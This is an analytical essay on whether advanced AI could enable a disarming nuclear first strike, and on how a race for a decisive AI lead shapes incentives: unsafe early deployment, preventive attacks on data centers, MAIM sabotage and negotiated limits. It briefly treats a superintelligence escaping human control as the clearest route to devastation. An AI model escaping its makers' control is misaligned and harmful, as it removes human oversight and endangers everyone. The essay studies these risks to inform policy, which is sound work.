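The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligent AI could give a state high confidence that a disarming strike would succeed. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and that nobody could test them together beforehand.

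The defender has many cheap ways to make the attack harder. It can build decoys, or move its forces according to coin tosses, which no AI could predict. Fearon relays a suggestion that the great powers put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies couldn't reach them. Even if the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the defender could retaliate in other ways, such as smuggling a bomb into a city or using Poseidon, Russia's long-range nuclear torpedo. Few of these measures require advanced AI, but some would be dangerous in themselves. A government that found a hidden enemy bomb in one of its cities might well treat it as the start of a war.

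Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, also expect deterrence to hold. They argued this in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and in a 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. They consider three ways to disarm a rival: destroying its weapons, cutting its leaders off from them, and intercepting its missiles.

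AI looks most useful for finding mobile launchers. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which supplies pictures for training an AI system. But the launchers' owner can hang netting over roads, build fake launchers or drive the real ones faster. To protect its submarines, it can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy and Pimpale both cite a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right about technology in general, but thinks one side could use AI to get many years ahead of the other.

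A cyberattack on command networks might delay retaliation but would be less likely to prevent it altogether. Some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground, and British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain orders to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country.

Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a missile defense system that could cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. That cost is a weak objection to Pimpale, who argues that prices will fall. Decoys are a better objection, because AI could make them cheaper too.

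Edward Geist of RAND questions whether more data would reveal where the weapons are. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Herbert Lin's (2025) review of Geist's book, explains two of Geist's reasons. The first is that some of the data will be wrong, and a computer needs a theory of what to ignore, which it cannot get from the same data. The second is that the work of fitting all the data together can grow faster than the available computing power. Lin adds that the second problem applies to the worst case, and that ordinary cases may be manageable, especially if an approximate answer will do. But a state hiding its weapons would try to create the worst case, and an approximate answer is not much use to an attacker who must find every submarine.

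Geist also expects AI to greatly help the side that is hiding, which seems the stronger argument. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", deception systems that combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and tricks against radar. The defender can test such tricks on its own submarines and launchers, while the attacker has to guess what it will face.

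### Finding everything at once

Suppose a state has 12 missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 54 per cent chance of destroying all 12. With a 99 per cent chance against each submarine, the chance of destroying them all is 89 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying the whole fleet, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.6 per cent against each submarine. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so missing even one submarine could be ruinous.

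Surprise helps here too. With only four submarines at sea, a 95 per cent chance against each gives 81 per cent for all four.

The chances may not be independent, however, because a trick that fools the sensors once may fool them every time. In the extreme case, where the attacker finds either every submarine or none, a 95 per cent chance of finding each one means a 95 per cent chance of finding all 12 and a 5 per cent chance that the entire fleet survives.

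Missile defense would have to be almost perfect to make up for one missed submarine. If it had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 200 warheads, two would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be about 13 per cent.

A first strike does not have to be perfect if the leader ordering it would accept the loss of a city. Most academic specialists think a strike that leaves even a tenth of a large arsenal intact is pointless. American policy has long put more weight on limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy says that how many surviving warheads would deter an attack is a political question rather than a technical one.

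An attacker could test part of its plan in peacetime by trailing enemy submarines, as the United States did in the Cold War. If a navy kept track of every enemy submarine at sea for months, even when the enemy tried new decoys, that would be strong evidence that submarines could no longer hide reliably. Outsiders would probably never see that evidence, because navies keep such records secret. Even successful trailing would not show whether the attacker could destroy all the submarines, launchers and silos within the same few minutes.

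### How long the lead would have to last

Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike, but puts the American lead over China at about seven months. He thinks a lead could grow, because better AI helps build its successor and because governments may stop researchers from carrying secrets between companies. A rival seven months behind in AI might also take years to match a huge network of satellites and interceptors. But the rival would only need to keep enough of its weapons safe from that network.

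Winter-Levy describes this as a race between AI progress turning into military advantage and the threatened state adapting. Pimpale estimates that new submarines would take five to seven years even if AI did nearly all the design work, so the defender could not replace its fleet in time. But it could much more quickly send more of its existing submarines to sea, disperse its launchers and build decoys.

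The defender would also need to notice the danger. Winter-Levy worries about software that finds weapons in data a state already collects, because a rival might not know the breakthrough had happened. Large construction projects are easier to see. Pimpale suggests the United States could secretly add radar to Starlink, the satellite internet network, but hiding 100,000 interceptors would be much harder. A purely secret program might therefore find the weapons but leave the attacker with little protection against any it missed.

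Prices and delivery times over the next few years should help settle this. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028, according to Pimpale, and is pursuing interceptors in space through its Golden Dome program. If unit prices fall tenfold and deployment takes months instead of years, Pimpale's forecast will look much stronger. If AI shortens design work but factories, testing and military training take as long as before, Fearon will look right that these are the main source of delay. The speed of Russian and Chinese countermeasures matters just as much.

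### When mistaken belief is enough

Fear of a first strike can be dangerous even if a strike would not be safe for the attacker. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

Only the state with the AI lead could disarm its enemy, whereas in Bostrom's altered Cold War either side could. The weaker state would gain little by attacking first, since its enemy could still retaliate, and in the two-state game its threshold for striking would stay high. But it might fear losing its weapons and prepare to launch at the first warning, or let junior commanders fire without orders. A false alarm could then start a war. The stronger state might also see those preparations, conclude that an attack was coming and strike first.

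Some evidence supports the early part of this story. Pimpale reports that fear of an American first strike was allegedly one reason China moved towards launch on warning. That posture is more dangerous, but it is still far short of war.

The stronger state could make its own mistake by wrongly believing that a strike would work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article on military uses of AI, describes periods of hype in which people think a new technology works better than it does. In Tan's calculation, even a small error of this kind could make an attack look worthwhile. But Lalwani doubts that a president would simply believe an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Fearon also thinks a planned attack is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in a crisis.

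War games could test part of this. Researchers could give experienced officials AI assessments with a hidden error rate and see whether the officials discount those assessments when the stakes are high and time is short. Records of real crises would be better evidence, especially if they showed that leaders changed alert levels because of their beliefs about a rival's AI.

### Would a precise strike still be Type-2a?

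Pimpale expects that better accuracy will allow very small nuclear warheads that cause little or no fallout. A counterforce strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make it easier for leaders to overcome the nuclear taboo. Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, is about 24,000 times higher than a death toll of 50,000, so a strike that killed that many could count as devastation only through its effect on the world economy.

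The low death toll depends on the attacker having excellent information. Winter-Levy notes that in most unclassified models, the attacker bombards the whole area where a mobile launcher may be hiding. An attacker unsure of the launcher's exact location would have to use more warheads or larger ones, and would kill more people.

Type-2a describes a level of technology, so technology that allows a precise strike could still qualify if the temptation to try one made devastation likely in some other way. The strike might fail, and surviving submarines might destroy the attacker's cities and provoke a full nuclear exchange. NATO's members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, so a Chinese strike on the United States could also bring in Britain and France, though Pimpale thinks it very unclear whether they would act. He also lists doomsday weapons, including biological ones,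 among the ways a desperate defender might try to restore deterrence.

Risk also accumulates over repeated strikes. If the leading state tried to disarm the other eight nuclear powers one at a time, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe at each attempt, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 57 per cent.

In the earlier model of devastation, a cleaner strike raises *p*, the yearly chance of an attack, because leaders would find it easier to order, but lowers *d*, the chance that an attack devastates civilization. If no further strikes are needed after the first and *d* is 10 per cent, the total risk can never exceed 10 per cent, however high *p* rises. A strike that really was safe and precise would therefore fall outside Type-2a, even if it gave the attacker a decisive strategic advantage. The label fits better if leaders wrongly believe the strike is safe, or if they would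 have to keep repeating it.

Better estimates of *d* would help most to settle the classification. Researchers could model deaths from the actual positions of silos, garrisons and nearby towns, and use climate models to estimate the effects of many small explosions. The response of the victim's allies would be much harder to predict, because their governments may not know what they would do until a strike happens.

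## How a race for a decisive AI lead changes incentives

A race for a decisive AI lead could cause devastation in two ways. A leading developer might launch an unsafe system for fear of losing to a less careful rival. Or a state falling behind might attack the leader before the lead became unbeatable.

### Launching before it is safe

Bostrom writes in a note that a leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. The choice resembles the one in his story of the bomb that might ignite the atmosphere.

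One might expect a big enough danger to make everybody stop. Tan argues that it would not. In his model, two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do, and the winner takes everything. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, π the chance that the system is safe, and *D* the loss that each state suffers if it is not. The state that deploys first can expect

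π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

and the state that comes second can expect

−(1 − π)*D*

The loser gets no prize but suffers the same catastrophe, so the term (1 − π)*D* appears in both lines and cancels when a state compares them. Coming first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Suppose that π = 0.8, *I* = 1 and *D* = 100. A state with no rival would deploy only for a prize worth more than about 26. A state that expected its rival to deploy first if it waited would deploy for any prize worth more than 1.25. If the prize is worth 10, deploying first is worth −13 on average and coming second −20, so each state rushes to deploy a system that it expects to leave it worse off than if neither deployed. Doubling *D* raises the first threshold to about 51 and leaves the second at 1.25. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region",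 and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. In a nuclear standoff, a larger *D* does deter a state from striking first, because the state can expect peace if it waits.

Tan also models a case that Bostrom's note mentions, in which a rival is "willing to take greater risks". Suppose a state thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. Launching first then cuts the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth 10 when *D* is 100. That would justify launching even if the prize were worthless. The size of the catastrophe matters again, but here a larger one strengthens the case for haste, so the developers most afraid of disaster have the most reason to hurry. Tan observes that the heads of several AI companies have defended their own speed in roughly this way, though they can't all be right that their company is the safest.

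### When restraint can hold

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risk, and exactly one gets there first. Both are likely to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived cost of acceleration. If the cost is greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

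A simplified version shows why. Suppose first place is worth 10 more than second, a country that accelerates alone always wins, and otherwise each country wins half the time. If at least one country accelerates, each suffers an extra expected loss of 12. The table gives one country's payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 5 | −12 |
| **Accelerate** | −2 | −7 |

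If both countries hold back, neither wants to switch to accelerating, because accelerating alone would lower its payoff from 5 to −2. If the extra loss were only 3, accelerating alone would raise its payoff to 7, and each country would accelerate whatever the other did.

The right-hand column shows Tan's result. Once the rival accelerates, both countries face the extra loss whatever this country does, so accelerating too gains it 5, and would still gain it 5 if the loss were 12,000. In the left-hand column, this country would create the danger itself by accelerating, so its choice depends on how large the danger is. The two models therefore differ mainly in whether the rival is already racing. Tan accepts this, writing that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race under way and assumes the rival is accelerating.

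A government will usually be unsure whether its rival will hold back. In this example, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival does the same is above 5/12, or about 42 per cent. If the extra loss were 50 instead of 12, a 10 per cent chance would be enough. So a greater shared danger can make restraint easier, provided the rival's choice is still open. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

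Tan's pessimism is more plausible near the end of a race. Suppose both states expect somebody to deploy when the prize reaches 26. Each would rather deploy at 25 than come second. But if both expect that, each would rather deploy at 24, and so on down to 1.25. Monitoring can stop this while neither state is close to a working system, because each can see that it has time. Tan warns that monitoring may later speed up deployment, because a state that sees its rival is about to launch may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

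It therefore matters a great deal whether a race has begun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argued that it had not, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers let anyone download many leading models. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. American policy is mixed. The United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, but Rendall and colleagues quote a September 2026 news report in which President Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They worry that such talk, which lowers China's estimate of *q* in the table, could persuade China to start racing.

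### A promise that nobody can enforce

The concern that rivals might attack the leader rests on an older argument about why wars happen. James Fearon, who doubts that AI could make a disarming strike safe, asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the stronger has an 80% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. On average, a war would leave the stronger state with 70 and the weaker with 10. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful split that gave the stronger state between 70 and 90 to war.

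Fearon gives two main reasons why states may fight anyway. They hide their true strength, and they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney applies both to superintelligence. Satellites can reveal the size of a data center but not the algorithms running inside it, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. Delaney thinks the problem of trust is worse.

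Suppose the stronger state will have superintelligence next year and can then take all 100. It would promise the weaker state 20 forever in return for peace now, and the weaker state would prefer that to the 10 it can expect from fighting. But next year nothing could make the stronger state keep its word. Other countries normally punish treaty-breakers by cutting trade or refusing to cooperate, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore them. Paying in advance would not help, because the winner could take the payment back. The weaker state therefore expects nothing from waiting, so it fights now for an expected 10. Delaney calls this a pre-emptive war, but in the terms used earlier it is a preventive attack.

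This commitment problem is only as serious as the expected loss of power. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, the weaker state could still retaliate later and would not have to rely on the stronger state's promise.

### What a rival would have to believe

Few states would attack a nuclear power merely because it was ahead in AI. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney examines when China might try to stop an American project (ASI is artificial superintelligence). His discussion implies that several things would have to be true at once:

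1. China expects to be almost powerless if the United States succeeds. A small or temporary American lead would not be enough.
2. It sees the breakthrough coming. If progress is too fast, China may have no time to react, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. Delaney thinks that a transition lasting months to years would probably leave time to respond. But he also notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.
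3. It does not trust American promises of restraint.
4. It has no safer way to protect itself, such as stealing the model or catching up.
5. It can do enough damage. The options run from cyberattacks and covert sabotage to missile strikes on data centers, and finally to a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across much of the country.
6. It would rather risk American retaliation than wait.

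A rough formula connects these conditions. Let *r* be the chance that the leader will dominate if left alone, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this, *W* the loss from being dominated and *K* the expected loss from attacking, including retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile when *r* × *s* × *W* is greater than *K*. Delaney puts the chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage at over 50 per cent. A reader who had also studied the question replied that it was under 10 per cent. If *s* is 0.5 and *W* is 100, attacking is worthwhile for any *K* below 25 when *r* is 50 per cent, but only for *K* below 5 when *r* is 10 per cent. Doubts about whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence therefore make preventive war less likely, if the rival's government shares them.

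Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a similar gamble would be most likely if the leading state's AI was visibly speeding up its own development. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could make it even more likely.

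### Racing to win

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case in 2024 for the United States to race. As Rendall and colleagues describe his argument, a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to work on safety, while a country level with its rival cannot. The leading country could also negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, though they oppose racing, add that researchers may need very capable systems to learn how to control them. And if the rival is certain to race, holding back may do little more than let it win.

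But this plan needs a large lead, and the rival has several ways to prevent one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance might require being many steps ahead, not just one. A rival could close such a gap by stealing the leading model. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies are generally at level two or three, and only the top level protects against the best-equipped states. The rival could also attack. Even a country that won the race might lose control of its own system, and then no country would have the advantage. The leading country also wouldn't necessarily use its lead to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intended.

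Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, question how much a state would gain by winning the race to AGI. If nuclear deterrence survives, the winner would not rule the world, though it might win proxy wars far more easily. If the United States lost the race, it might no longer be able to protect its interests abroad, but it could still defend its own territory. If AGI threatens deterrence, everyone is in danger. States might build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. A weak state might threaten to set off a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defense could prevent.

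This argument shows the danger of victory more convincingly than it removes the motive to seek it. A government that expected deterrence to fail would still rather be the side with the working arsenal. Even if deterrence held, losing influence over most of the world would be a serious defeat. But Goldstein and Salib weaken the idea that winning would bring safety. The threat of a deliberate nuclear winter is also one of the clearest ways an AI lead could cause harm on Bostrom's scale, even if the leader never intended to kill anyone.

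### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, and they think this threat should discourage everyone from trying.

Threatening a rival's data centers is attractive largely because it doesn't require trust. A state that can't believe its rival's promises can still make the threat, since data centers are few, large and fairly easy to damage. It can begin with cyberattacks, which show that it is serious and leave time to negotiate before anyone fires a missile. If the threat works, both sides slow down and researchers gain time to make AI safe.

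Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be disempowered, a 60 per cent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of the whole sequence, and about a 17 per cent chance that China carries out the sabotage or attack but the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they illustrate how a policy meant to prevent war could cause one.

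Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, but MAIM threatens a preventive attack, because a rival's project has to be stopped before it succeeds. A state therefore has to decide when a rival's research has gone too far, and there is no obvious line. The leading state could add computing power gradually, never giving its rival a clear moment to act. Delaney replies that uncertainty about the line may also deter, as it does when Russian aircraft approach NATO airspace.

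Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM would become more dangerous over time. As AI projects improve their defenses against hackers and saboteurs, missiles may become the only way left to threaten them. A government might then bomb a data center because it wrongly believed that a secret project was inside. Better algorithms could eventually make large data centers unnecessary, leaving no good target. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might want to put data centers far from cities and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening and interfere without killing many people. But weaker security would also make AI models easier to steal.

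### Negotiating limits

An agreement to limit AI development could address both the unsafe launch and the preventive attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is dangerous even for the winner, which gives every state a selfish reason to prefer mutual restraint. If so, the states are in the trust dilemma described above, and they mostly need evidence that the other side is holding back. Training the most advanced models still takes large computing centers, which inspectors could monitor. The Cold War also shows that enemies can cooperate on particular dangers. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They suggest similarly sharing AI safety research, since no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Sharing this research could help even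 if broader negotiations failed.

Enforcement is much harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for it and mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point. But sanctions might not deter a government that expected to dominate the world before the sanctions did much damage. Better algorithms that need less computing power would also make cheating easier to hide.

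Tan suggests reducing the temptation to launch first by sharing the winner's gains. With the numbers used earlier, the loser would have to receive about 49 per cent of the prize before states would wait as long as their joint interest required. A promise to share might make a state less eager to launch first, but Delaney argues that a dominant state can break this kind of promise.

Delaney's most interesting proposal is to build the leader's promise into its AI. The leader could train the system to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. The rival would then be trusting the AI instead of the government that owned it, so it would need a way to inspect the system. The leader would have to be willing to limit its own power, and alignment would have to be much better than anyone can demonstrate today.

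In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This could make falling behind less frightening, but it would do little to stop another country from launching an unsafe system.

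### A stable end and a dangerous approach

An unsafe launch of a superintelligence fits Bostrom's definition of a Type-2a vulnerability most directly, because a system that escaped human control could cause the devastation itself. A decisive strategic advantage alone does not meet the definition, since its holder might prevail without mass destruction. An early attack on the AI leader's data centers would also fall far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation unless it escalated.

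Bostrom writes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, it would be "theoretically satisfactory" if one superpower became strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. He adds in a note that such a power would already amount to a weak or latent form of global governance, and that it might act faster than a group of states negotiating a treaty. He is describing what could stabilize the world, not recommending it, and he says there may be other reasons to want legitimate institutions. A superpower could also hardly impose order if it had lost control of its own AI.

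But until one state is dominant, its rivals can still attack. The more complete its future control, the more they stand to lose by waiting. That control would make the end state stable, but the prospect of it raises both *r* and *W* in the formula above.

If the leader in an AI race moves slowly, it has more time to make its system safe, but its rivals have more time to notice and attack. Moving quickly or in secret gives them less warning but leaves less time for testing. The leader could reassure its rivals by giving them a real share of control over the system, but it would give up the decisive advantage it sought.
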